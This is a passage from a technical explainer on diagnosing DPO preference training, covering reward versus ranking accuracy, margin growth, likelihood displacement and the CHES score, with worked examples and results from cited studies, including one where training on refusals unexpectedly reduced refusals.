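$$g = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}, \qquad c = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)}$$

The reward margin is then $m = \beta(g + c)$. If $c$ is positive, the reference model gives the rejected response the higher probability.

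Reward accuracy counts a pair as correct if $m > 0$, so it tests whether the policy favours the chosen response more than the reference model does. Ranking accuracy counts a pair as correct if $g > 0$, so it tests whether the policy gives the chosen response the higher probability. Here is a pair on which they disagree:

| Response | Reference log-probability | Policy log-probability | Log-ratio |
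|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | −120 | −115 | +5 |
| Rejected | −100 | −103 | −3 |

With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin is 0.8 and the loss is 0.371, so reward accuracy counts the pair as correct. Training has reduced the ratio of the rejected response's probability to the chosen one's from about 485 million under the reference model to about 163,000 under the policy. The rejected response is still more likely, so ranking accuracy counts the pair as wrong.

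TRL logs only reward accuracy. Computing ranking accuracy requires no generation, just the policy's log-probabilities for each pair.

Length complicates ranking accuracy, because every extra token lowers a response's total log-probability and chosen responses are often longer. A length-normalised version divides each response's log-probability by its number of tokens. However, nobody has a clear way to sample text from length-normalised probabilities, so this version may not describe what the model writes.

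### Ranking accuracy in public models

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) tested 14 open models on 1,000 examples from each of six preference datasets. Four of the models had been trained with DPO or RLHF: Llama 2 7B Chat, Gemma 7B IT, Tulu 2 7B DPO and Zephyr 7B DPO. On most datasets, these four ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly. The main exception was a synthetic dataset on which three of the four exceeded 94% after length normalisation.

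For Tulu and Zephyr, the team also tested the supervised models from before DPO. Each cell gives the length-normalised accuracy first and then the accuracy from total log-probabilities:

| Model | Anthropic HH-RLHF | Stanford Human Preferences | Alpaca Farm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 2 7B before DPO | 51.8% / 46.7% | 44.4% / 23.4% | 53.2% / 41.9% |
| Tulu 2 7B after DPO | 51.4% / 46.1% | 45.3% / 23.4% | 53.4% / 42.1% |
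| Zephyr 7B before DPO | 49.5% / 46.2% | 43.9% / 23.5% | 54.5% / 41.5% |
| Zephyr 7B after DPO | 50.9% / 46.5% | 42.5% / 23.4% | 54.3% / 42.1% |

No figure changes by more than 1.4 points, which is within the sampling error for 1,000 pairs. Public models may have trained on data that differs from these tests, though, so low scores could just reflect poor generalisation.

To rule that out, Chen and colleagues ran DPO themselves on HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations with an assistant, and tracked 1,000 of the training pairs. They used GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B, with three random seeds each. In the Pythia run they describe in most detail, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the wrongly ranked pairs by the step with the lowest validation loss. The loss fell throughout, but the margin grew mostly on pairs the model already ranked correctly. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only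 long after that step, when the model was overfitting.

### The loss needed to correct a ranking

A short theorem from the same paper explains why so few rankings change. The policy ranks a pair correctly when $g \ge 0$, which is the same condition as $m \ge \beta c$. Since the loss on a pair falls as its margin grows, the ranking is correct if and only if

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(x, y_c, y_r) \le -\log \sigma(\beta c)$$

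In the example above, $c$ is 20 and $\beta$ is 0.1, so the margin has to reach 2 and the loss has to fall to 0.127. The current loss of 0.371 is well short of that. The required loss drops quickly as $c$ increases:

| Reference log-ratio $c$ | Margin needed at β = 0.1 | Loss needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.474 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.313 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.127 |
| 50 | 5 | 0.0067 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.000045 |

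By contrast, if $c$ is −20, the policy still ranks the pair correctly even if the loss rises to 2.13. The average loss is therefore a poor measure of how many rankings are correct.

A log-ratio of 20 isn't extreme. If the average token has a log-probability of −2, ten extra tokens in the chosen response are enough to produce it. The hardest pairs in HH-RLHF had log-ratios above 400. In one, a user says they will check reviews of VPN services. The chosen response is a long paragraph of further advice, and the rejected response is "You're welcome." Here $c$ is 457.6, so at $\beta = 0.1$ the loss would have to fall to about 10⁻²⁰ for the policy to rank the responses correctly. The actual loss, averaged over three seeds, was 3.05, far above its starting value, so training had moved the policy in the wrong direction on this pair.

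This example also shows why a policy that ranks responses wrongly can still write well. A policy could answer at length nearly every time and still give "You're welcome." a higher probability than any single long answer, because the probability of answering at length is spread over a vast number of possible paragraphs. Chen and colleagues use ranking accuracy only to study what preference training does, and do not recommend it as a measure of quality.

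Even a perfectly trained policy would get some rankings wrong. If people's true reward is higher for the chosen response than for the rejected one by $\Delta r$, the ideal solution of the objective that DPO and RLHF share has $g = \Delta r/\beta - c$. Suppose 73% of people prefer the chosen response, so that $\Delta r = 1$. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $c = 20$, the ideal policy has $g = -10$ and ranks the pair wrongly, because the KL penalty outweighs the preference.

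That limit explains only part of the low scores. Chen and colleagues calculated the ideal accuracy on Alpaca Farm, which records several people's votes on each pair, for five values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 10. The median ideal accuracy was between 73% and 98% after length normalisation, compared with actual scores of 53% or 54%. The ideal assumes training on those same preferences, so the gap overstates how badly DPO fits its own data.

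Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, call policies with $m > 0$ and $g < 0$ the "undesirable solution space". They argue that DPO can become stuck there because its gradient weakens as the margin grows. The gradient's weight on a pair is proportional to $\sigma(-m)$, which starts at 0.5 however the reference model ranks the pair. By the time a pair with $\beta c = 2$ reaches the correct order, $\sigma(-m)$ has fallen to 0.12, which still leaves a usable gradient. For a pair with $\beta c = 10$, it is only 0.00005 at that point, so their argument is strongest for pairs that the reference model misranks by a wide margin.

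To fix this, they subtract an extra, pair-specific amount from the margin inside the loss, so the policy has to favour the chosen response more strongly. With Llama 3 8B Instruct, this raised the Arena-Hard win rate from DPO's 28.9% to 32.6%. The gain is consistent with rankings mattering, but the new loss also changes how much each pair contributes to training.

### Accuracy and win rate

Chen and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether ranking accuracy tracks the quality of generated text. In one, they saved checkpoints of Pythia 2.8B during a single epoch of DPO and used GPT-4 to compare 500 of the policy's responses with the reference model's. Early in training, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together. As the weights moved further from their starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell. The test loss was still falling too, so an engineer watching only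 the loss and ranking accuracy would not have seen that the responses were getting worse.

In the other experiment, they varied the influence of the reference model by multiplying its term by a factor $\gamma$:

$$\mathcal{L}^{\gamma}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta(g + \gamma c)\big)\big]$$

Setting $\gamma = 1$ gives ordinary DPO, and $\gamma = 0$ removes the reference model from the loss. The loss on a pair must fall below $-\log\sigma(\beta\gamma c)$ for the ranking to be correct. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $c = 20$, this threshold is 0.018 at $\gamma = 2$ and 0.313 at $\gamma = 0.5$, so a smaller $\gamma$ makes rankings easier to correct. The team trained models at nine values of $\gamma$ from 0 to 2. Ranking accuracy and win rate moved in the same direction when $\gamma$ was 1.25 or more, but not over the whole range.

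Chen and colleagues suspect that increasing the margin too much damages writing ability the model acquired in pretraining. As in the earlier example with A, B and C, the policy can also move probability to text outside the dataset. The experiments used one fairly small model and one dataset, and measured distance by the change in weights, so they don't give a threshold that applies to other runs.

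Rafailov and colleagues' 2024 study of over-optimisation covered a much wider range of settings. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, with seven values of $\beta$ and three losses. Besides DPO, they used SLiC, which stops pushing a pair once its margin reaches a fixed target, and IPO, which penalises the margin's squared distance from a target. They plotted reward accuracy and loss against GPT-4 win rates.

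For DPO and SLiC, neither metric correlated more than very weakly with win rate. For IPO, reward accuracy correlated weakly and positively with win rate, but model size explained all of it. Larger models fitted the preference pairs better and wrote better summaries, and the correlation disappeared among models of the same size.

These plots don't contradict the early agreement in the Pythia checkpoints. They combine policies near the reference model with others far from it, and a relationship that reverses with distance can disappear in pooled results. They also use reward accuracy rather than ranking accuracy. But they do show that an engineer can't choose between runs with different settings by picking the one with the highest reward accuracy.

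The size of the margin is no better a guide. Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, report a correlation of only about 0.13 between margin and accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter model with SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model, and varied how strongly the loss limits the margin. The final margin ranged from 341 to 1,605, while accuracy on downstream tests stayed between 49% and 52%.

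*Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) compares 16 DPO configurations for models that use software tools. A positive chosen reward was a better guide to the best checkpoint than margin or accuracy, since the margin can be large even when the probability of correct responses has fallen.

### Where accuracy is a useful measure

One reason to track ranking accuracy is that it needs only log-probabilities, whereas measuring win rate requires new responses and a judge at every checkpoint. Deng, Feng and Lei (2025), in *AMaPO*, therefore treat ranking accuracy as a practical guide during training, within a limited range of KL divergence from the reference model. Their method, AMaPO, puts more of the gradient on wrongly ranked pairs. When they varied its $\beta$ setting on Llama 3 8B, ranking accuracy and win rate rose and fell together,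 and both peaked near the same value.

Their comparison of methods gives a less tidy picture. Each cell shows ranking accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback pairs, followed by the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 after a correction for length:

| Starting model | DPO | SimPO | AMaPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Base | 64.7% / 18.2% | 78.1% / 22.0% | 77.3% / 26.4% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 79.2% / 40.3% | 84.5% / 44.7% | 84.0% / 46.1% |
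| Mistral 7B Base | 69.7% / 15.1% | 78.0% / 21.5% | 79.3% / 24.3% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 82.2% / 26.8% | 81.4% / 32.1% | 82.9% / 34.5% |

Where DPO is far behind on accuracy, it also has the lowest win rate. Small differences in accuracy are a less reliable guide to win rate. On both Llama models, SimPO has slightly higher accuracy than AMaPO but a lower win rate, and on Mistral Instruct, SimPO has a higher win rate than DPO despite slightly lower accuracy.

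All of these accuracies are above the 60% that most public models failed to reach in 2024, so 60% isn't a fixed limit of preference training. One likely reason they are higher is that the training and test pairs here come from the same source.

An average can also hide how much a model relies on style. Deng and colleagues tested the same models on RM-Bench, which separates correctness from style. After DPO, Mistral 7B Base ranked 89.8% of pairs correctly when the better response also had the better style, but only 18.7% when it had the worse style. The model would therefore have scored well on a validation set in which most chosen responses also had the better style.

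When developers use a DPO-trained model to rank answers rather than write them, accuracy is the target itself. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) uses DPO to train models that score answers to legal questions. A good response follows from the retrieved documents, or declines to answer if they are insufficient. The score is the policy's average log-probability per token, so the accuracy reported on the paper's legal benchmark is length-normalised ranking accuracy.

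For Ministral-8B, the best training data raised preference accuracy from 59.3% to 84.9%. Much of the gain came from removing response length as a clue to which answer was preferred. Accuracy reached only 61.9% with the original legal pairs, but rose to 81.8% after the team rewrote refusals and rejected answers to be closer in length to the preferred answers. The team did not test whether the models also write better legal answers.

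A separate reward model may still rank responses better. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) examines why rewards computed from a language model's own probabilities often generalise less accurately than those from a network trained to output a score.

Comparisons of accuracy before and after training can also mislead when the two figures use different scores. In *AgenticGen* (2026), an advertising system, average preference accuracy rose from 50.2% to 57.4% after DPO. The first figure comes from ranking responses by their probability, and the second from ranking them by implicit reward. The implicit reward can't provide a starting figure because it is zero for every response before training. Part of the apparent gain may therefore come from the change of score.

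### Why the margin keeps growing after accuracy levels off

Reward accuracy counts a pair as correct whether its margin is 0.01 or 10, but a larger margin always lowers the loss a little further. Once most pairs are in the right order, accuracy has little room to improve, while the gradient continues to increase their margins.

Xu and colleagues worked out the growth for a simplified model with only two possible responses. As before, $\Delta$ is the margin before multiplication by $\beta$, which equals $g + c$. With a suitable unit of training time $t$, it follows

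$$\frac{d\Delta}{dt} = \beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta), \qquad \Delta(t) \approx \frac{1}{\beta}\log(\beta^2 t) \text{ for large } t$$

The right-hand side of the first equation is always positive, so $\Delta$ never stops growing, but each doubling of training time adds only about $0.69/\beta$. In IPO, by contrast, the gradient reverses once $\Delta$ passes the target.

With Qwen3-8B, $\Delta$ reached 1,540 after 2,000 steps of DPO but stayed near its target of 5 with IPO. Six more models from five families showed the same contrast. The predicted curve explained 85% of the variance in the Qwen run after the team fitted its constants, so the continued growth of $\Delta$ is better established than the exact shape of the curve.

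Inconsistent labels put a limit on the margin. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels is wrong, the pushes in opposite directions balance at $\Delta = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$. Xu and colleagues tested this by flipping labels on purpose. The plain formula gave values about a quarter of those they measured, so the table uses their version with one constant fitted to the run without flipped labels:

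| Labels flipped | Predicted limit | Measured final value |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | none | 1,041 |
| 5% | 130 | 114 |
| 10% | 97 | 97 |
| 20% | 61 | 64 |

Flipping one label in twenty cut the final margin by a factor of nine, so if two runs use different datasets, the one with the smaller margin may just have noisier labels. The limit on the margin also depends on conflicting labels in the training data. Many datasets label each pair only once, so nothing directly contradicts that label, and a model that memorises individual pairs can keep widening their margins. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) describes the same problem for unanimous labels, which a model can fit perfectly only with an infinite margin.

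### Margins near zero and accuracy near 50%

Every margin is zero at the first step, so a strict test for positive margins gives an accuracy of 0%, although rounding errors can produce almost any other value. If accuracy then stays near 50%, the policy isn't learning a preference that holds across the pairs. With 64 pairs in a batch, the standard error is about 6 percentage points, so engineers need to average over many batches or use a large held-out set to tell slow progress from none.

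The margin helps narrow down the cause. If it stays almost exactly zero even after division by $\beta$, the problem is probably in the updates, as with a loss stuck at 0.693. If individual margins grow, some positive and some negative, but average near zero, the policy is changing and the labels are a more likely cause. They may be close to random, or a script may have swapped the chosen and rejected responses in about half the pairs.

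*Learning from Saturated Data* (2026) gives an example of weak labels in DPO on school mathematics problems. When a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters judged the responses, the margin stayed near zero. Its scores had a mean rank correlation of −0.20 with those of a 30-billion-parameter judge. With the larger judge's labels the margin grew steadily, and it grew most with labels based on inverse entropy, a measure of the model's confidence. The margin thus reflects how easily the policy can learn the labels, which isn't the same as how good they are.

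As with the loss, a large gap between training and held-out accuracy points to memorisation, and disagreement between labellers keeps held-out accuracy below 100%.

An accuracy near 50% can come from a model that favours one answer rather than from random guessing. On yes-or-no questions about US housing law, Franzone and colleagues found that Ministral-8B almost always ranked "Yes" above "No" before DPO. It was right on 100% of the questions whose answer was yes and 0.3% of the others, for a balanced accuracy of 50.2%. After DPO, its accuracy fell to 60.7% on the "yes" questions and rose to 74.2% on the others. The original bias and the drop on the "yes" questions were visible only when the pairs were split by answer, not in the overall accuracy.

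## Log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses

The reward margin is a difference, so it doesn't show whether either response has become more or less likely. Suppose two DPO runs with $\beta = 0.1$ both reach a log-ratio gap of 10 on the same preference pair:

| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Change in chosen log-probability | +2 | −30 |
| Change in rejected log-probability | −8 | −40 |
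| Chosen reward | +0.2 | −3.0 |
| Rejected reward | −0.8 | −4.0 |
| Reward margin | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Loss | 0.313 | 0.313 |

The chosen response is about seven times as probable as before training in run A, but its probability has fallen by a factor of about ten trillion in run B. The loss, margin and reward accuracy are identical in both runs because both responses can lose probability while their ratio moves in the preferred direction, as *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports that in a real run, with a 410-million-parameter Pythia model trained on HH-RLHF, both log-probabilities fell while the gap between them widened.

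A DPO log is enough to tell the two runs apart. Dividing the chosen reward by $\beta$ gives the average change in the chosen responses' log-probability since training began. The raw log-probability curves show the same change, but they also vary with the length and subject of the responses in each batch, so the reward curves are usually easier to read.

In run B, the log-probability falls by an average of only 0.15 per token over a 200-token response, which lowers a typical token's probability by about 14%.

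### Where the lost probability goes

The probabilities of all possible responses sum to one, so if the chosen and rejected responses lose probability, other responses must gain it. A single long response can lose only a negligible amount, since a log-probability of −200, for example, is a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷. But the same weights determine the probability of every response, so a large fall for one often comes with a fall for many similar ones, which together can hold a substantial share of the probability.

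Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) showed this link between similar responses in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. After one gradient step on a single pair, the chosen response and another similar in meaning became more probable, the rejected response became less probable, and unrelated responses barely changed. But after a step on a whole dataset, many chosen responses became less probable. They attribute this partly to updates for one pair affecting related responses in other pairs.

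The DPO loss doesn't determine where the probability ends up, as the earlier example with responses A, B and C showed. Rafailov and colleagues observed this when they trained a small network on a single preference between two sequences. With DPO, IPO and SLiC, the network moved a substantial share of its probability to sequences outside the pair.

When training lowers the probability of a response, the lost probability often moves to whatever the model was already most likely to write. Suppose a model chooses among four tokens with probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, and training pushes down the last one. A gradient step on the logits (the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities) lowers that token's logit and raises each of the others in proportion to its token's current probability. With a step size of 1, the new probabilities are 0.80, 0.14, 0.06 and 0.002. The two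 middle tokens lose probability even though training pushed down only the last one.

In the DPO experiments in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), the model's probability collapsed onto its single most likely sequence, while chosen and unseen responses became less likely. The paper calls this the squeezing effect. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) found the same pattern in models that write code. Every 100 updates, the researchers measured the log-probabilities of several types of response to 500 prompts. Supervised fine-tuning made the chosen responses more likely, whereas DPO made every type less likely, especially the rejected responses and close variants of them.

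Lowering the probability of rejected responses can also be useful. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separated this part of the DPO update from the part that raises the probability of chosen responses. Lowering rejected responses had no clear effect on the responses the model moved toward on familiar kinds of prompts, but it did affect them on unfamiliar prompts later in training. The paper suggests this may help explain why DPO generalises better than supervised fine-tuning.

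### Likelihood displacement

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the usual term, likelihood displacement, for training that lowers both the preference loss and the average log-probability of the chosen responses. The paper calls the displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

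A short calculation shows how training on a single pair can lower the chosen response. Let $g_c$ and $g_r$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities with respect to the model's weights. A small DPO step with learning rate $\eta$ then changes the chosen log-probability by approximately

$$\eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big(\|g_c\|^2 - g_c \cdot g_r\big)$$

The first term in the brackets is the direct effect of pushing up the chosen response, and the second is the side effect of pushing down the rejected one. If the two gradients point in similar directions and $g_r$ is larger, the second term outweighs the first and the chosen response becomes less likely. The loss falls either way, because the log-ratio gap changes in proportion to $\|g_c - g_r\|^2$, which is never negative.

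Overlapping gradients are common. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, found that the product $g_c \cdot g_r$ was positive for 71.4% of UltraFeedback test pairs with a supervised Llama 3 8B model. A positive product always pushes the chosen response's log-probability down, though not always by enough to cause a net decrease. In some pairs the two responses are almost the same, and one UltraFeedback question has "Female." as both its chosen and its rejected answer.

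Razin and colleagues showed that displacement can occur even with one prompt and one-token answers. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. They first fine-tuned three models on the preferred answers, then ran DPO on one random prompt. The probabilities are averages over ten runs, measured at the largest fall:

| Model | Preference | Probability of chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
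|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Variants of "Yes" |
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | A variant of "No", but also "Yes" |
| Gemma 2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Variants of "Yes" |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Variants of "No", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Variants of "Yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Variants of "Sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

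The size of a fall in probability doesn't indicate how harmful it is. The largest fall in the table was harmless because the tokens that gained probability were the same word in lower case or with a space in front. The fall for Gemma's "No" was much smaller, but the opposite answer became more likely.

The opposite answer can gain probability because of how a language model computes logits. The model represents the text so far as a vector, the hidden embedding, and each token has its own vector, the unembedding. A token's logit is the dot product of the two. Training on "No" over "Never" moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector, so the logits that rise most are those of tokens whose unembeddings align with this difference.

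Suppose, with invented numbers, that the unembeddings are (2, 0) for "No", (3, 1) for "Never" and (−2, 0) for "Yes". The difference between "No" and "Never" is (−1, −1). A step equal to this difference raises the logit of "Yes" by 2 and lowers those of "No" by 2 and "Never" by 4. If the probabilities start at 0.85 for "No", 0.10 for "Yes" and 0.05 for "Never", they become 0.13, 0.86 and 0.001. "Yes" is now the most likely answer, even though the model favours "No" over "Never" by 126 to 1 instead of 17 to 1, which lowers the loss.

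### The CHES score

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similarity called the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $H_c$ be the sum of the model's hidden embeddings over the token positions of the chosen response, and $H_r$ the same sum for the rejected one:

$$\text{CHES} = H_c \cdot H_r - \|H_c\|^2$$

This score has the same form as the bracket in the gradient calculation, with the sign reversed and hidden embeddings in place of gradients. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's log-probability. The derivation assumes that training can move each hidden embedding freely, and it sets several varying coefficients to 1, so it needed testing on real models.

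The team computed the score for every pair in UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm, which takes one pass over the data and no training. They then ran DPO on separate subsets of 512 pairs, centred on the 0th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 100th percentiles of the score. On UltraFeedback, ranking the subsets by score gave the same order as ranking them by displacement for every model. Chosen responses became more likely after training on low-scoring pairs and much less likely after training on high-scoring ones. Two simpler measures, the edit distance between the responses and the similarity of their last hidden embeddings, did not predict displacement.

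In high-scoring pairs, the rejected response was often longer than the chosen one. Hidden embeddings of different responses nearly always have a positive dot product, so a longer rejected response adds more positive terms to the score. To remove this dependence on length, the team filtered the data with a length-normalised score.

### When training on refusals reduced refusals

The paper's most serious example comes from safety training, where Razin and colleagues wanted to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two responses to every unsafe prompt in the SORRY-Bench test set, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. Refusals always ranked above non-refusals, and a reward model decided between two responses of the same type. The researchers then used DPO to train each model on its own pairs.

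| Model | Refusal rate before DPO | Refusal rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

These rates are for the training prompts, and rates on held-out prompts fell similarly. The training included no examples that rewarded helpfulness, so a trade-off between safety and helpfulness can't explain the result.

The models already refused most requests, so both responses were refusals for over 70% of the prompts. Many updates therefore lowered the probability of one refusal in favour of another, much like preferring "No" over "Never". The log-probability of the preferred refusals fell, and the models began to comply with requests they had previously refused. The refusal rate also dropped when the training data contained only pairs of refusals, or only pairs of non-refusals.

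Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores prevented the drop in refusal rate, and keeping up to 15% worked about as well. Adding a supervised loss on the chosen responses also prevented the drop, but filtering raised the refusal rate more. With a dataset of more varied responses labelled by people, the chosen responses gained probability and the refusal rate didn't fall.

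The experiment shows that displacement can reverse the effect of training, but not that it usually does. Refusals are an unusually clear case because the two responses are often nearly identical, and the main alternative to them is the behaviour that training should remove. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has often improved general instruction following, which suggests that displacement is often harmless in that setting.

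### Why some fall is expected

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, argue that the log-probability of chosen responses should fall in a standard DPO run. Their argument starts from the average implicit reward of responses that the reference model itself would write:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

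The divergence on the right is the forward KL, which averages over the reference model's responses, whereas the penalty in the RLHF objective averages over the policy's. The average on the left therefore starts at zero and becomes negative once the policy differs from the reference model.

To apply the equation to chosen responses, they assume that developers first fine-tuned the reference model on those same responses, so that its distribution approximates theirs. The average chosen reward is then approximately $-\beta$ times the forward KL. Suppose half the chosen responses are good and half are mediocre, and the reference model has learned that mix. If DPO moves the policy to 90% good and 10% mediocre, the average change in log-probability is 0.5 × log 1.8 + 0.5 × log 0.2 = −0.51, so the average chosen reward is negative even though the policy has improved.

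The assumption fails if the reference model never trained on the chosen responses. In the paper's experiments with Pythia 2.8B on Reddit summaries, both rewards fell when supervised fine-tuning came first, but the chosen reward stayed above zero without it. The assumption is also doubtful when another model wrote the chosen responses, as in Olmo 3's training, unless the developers fine-tuned on those responses first.

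It fails in a different way when the reference model writes both responses in every pair. The chosen responses are then better than the reference model's average output, so an improving policy may well make them more likely. The equation still holds for chosen and rejected responses together, because labelling only sorts them into two groups. On held-out pairs of this kind, the midpoint of the two reward curves is an estimate of $-\beta$ times the forward KL. If these values were held-out averages for runs A and B, the midpoints would be −0.3 and −3.5, giving forward KL divergences of 3 and 35. The chosen reward is the midpoint plus half the margin, so it becomes negative once $\beta$ times the forward KL exceeds half the margin.

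In their study of over-optimisation, Rafailov and colleagues tested whether the fall in the likelihood of chosen responses harms quality. They estimated the forward KL from the chosen reward on held-out pairs and plotted it against GPT-4 win rates. In their set-up, win rates first rose as chosen responses became less likely, then declined. The pattern was similar for the usual KL divergence.

This argument doesn't explain every case of displacement, since Razin and colleagues also observed it in base models that had no supervised fine-tuning before DPO. The equation gives the size of an average fall but doesn't identify which responses gain probability. The chosen reward can fall in both the refusal experiment and a successful summarisation run.

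### Higher likelihood and output quality

In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) tested whether keeping the probabilities of chosen responses high produces better models. They trained Cohere's Command R models of 7 and 35 billion parameters with DPO, IPO and a hinge loss related to SLiC, using six settings for each. The two datasets were UltraFeedback, with 62,600 training pairs, and a private collection of over 100,000. To measure quality, they used a reward model to score the trained models' responses to 433 prompts and those of five other models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, then converted the difference between the two scores into a win probability.

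The best results usually had intermediate likelihoods for both chosen and rejected responses. A higher likelihood for chosen responses did not reliably improve the win probability, and neither did a larger gap between chosen and rejected ones. A curve with one bend fitted the relationship between chosen likelihood and win probability better than a straight line, reducing the error by 24% for the 7B model and 26% for the 35B model. With DPO and IPO, runs with very large gaps often got worse after 1,000 steps.

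Likelihood did track one ability, factual recall. Models that kept chosen responses more likely scored higher on Natural Questions and TriviaQA, while models with lower likelihoods wrote more varied text. A moderate fall in likelihood may therefore help a model's open-ended writing while hurting its factual recall.

Several developers, including those of Llama 3.1 and Nemotron, add a loss term that directly rewards high probability for chosen responses. Shi and colleagues found that this term had little effect on quality unless it changed the likelihood, and that raising the likelihood too far could make results worse. Yang, Jiang and colleagues had better results with DPO-Shift, which multiplies the rejected reward in the loss by a factor below 1. This made chosen responses more likely but reduced the margin, and it could outperform DPO on MT-Bench for Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2 7B. They recommend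 factors close to 1, which fits Shi and colleagues' finding that moderate likelihoods work best. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) instead changes the divergence from which the loss is derived.

### Entropy and probability mass of the top tokens

Shi and colleagues also looked for a sign that the fall had gone too far. They examined the ten most likely next tokens and computed the entropy of their probabilities:

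$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{10} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

The entropy is high when the ten tokens are about equally likely and low when one dominates. In the DPO and IPO runs, it rose at first as the chosen responses lost their probability advantage over alternatives, and the win probability rose with it. Later the entropy began to fall, often when the win probability peaked. The researchers attribute the fall to tokens from the chosen responses becoming too unlikely and other tokens becoming dominant.

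With the hinge loss, entropy kept rising while quality declined. The warning sign was a fall in the combined probability of the ten most likely tokens, which meant the model was more likely to pick a token outside that group. Such a flat distribution can cause faults like switching language mid-response. The two indicators detected different failures under different losses, so an engineer who monitored only entropy would have missed the problem with the hinge loss.

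These indicators are more informative than the chosen log-probability alone because they show what happens to competing tokens. The evidence for them is still preliminary, since both models belong to one family and the judge was a private reward model. The researchers suggest stopping when entropy falls below a threshold, without specifying it. They also give the maximum entropy as 1, whereas the formula gives 3.32 for ten equally likely tokens, so anyone copying the method should look for a change of direction rather than a particular value.

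### Chosen rewards in a tool-calling agent

*Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning*, the 2026 study in which a positive chosen reward was the best guide to checkpoints, trained Qwen3.5-9B on 161 pairs from simulated customer service. Each pair starts at the point where a successful and a failed attempt took different actions. The paper gives figures for three of its 16 configurations:

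| Training | Chosen reward | Margin | Accuracy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.20, 100 steps | +0.03 | 2.83 | 0.93 | Best overall score |
| β = 0.20, 150 steps | −0.28 | 3.93 | 0.91 | Score on banking tasks collapsed to 0.01 |
| β = 0.15, 150 steps, higher learning rate | −1.16 | 5.05 | 0.94 | Severe forgetting on airline and retail tasks |

Margin or accuracy would have led to choosing the worst of the three. The chosen responses were the model's own successful actions, so a lower probability for them meant that the model had become less likely to repeat what worked. In a run whose reference model had trained on an ordinary mix of chosen responses, the same negative values could occur while the model improved.

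The evidence is thin because it comes from one model and a small dataset, with no repeated training runs to show how much results vary. The best configuration raised the average score only from 0.338 to 0.355, on the same tasks that the training pairs came from.

### A flat chosen reward with damage elsewhere

A stable chosen reward doesn't guarantee that a model keeps its other abilities. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained Qwen3.5-4B on 647 pairs about company filings, with eight random seeds. The loss used log-probabilities per token and added a supervised term to keep the chosen responses likely. The average margin was about 7 by the end of training. At every checkpoint, at least 96% of the margin came from the fall in the rejected reward, while the chosen reward stayed close to zero.

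Yuan then tested three tasks with exact answers. Extraction means copying three details from a passage, the JSON task means writing a structured tool call, and routing means assigning a query to one of five labels. The last column is the change in the log-probability of the correct answers:

| Task | Accuracy before DPO | Accuracy after DPO | Change in log-probability per token |
|---|---|---|---|
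| Extraction | 97.5% | 97.0% | −0.15 |
| JSON | 98.8% | 95.2% | −1.04 |
| Routing | 93.8% | 63.6% | −1.47 |

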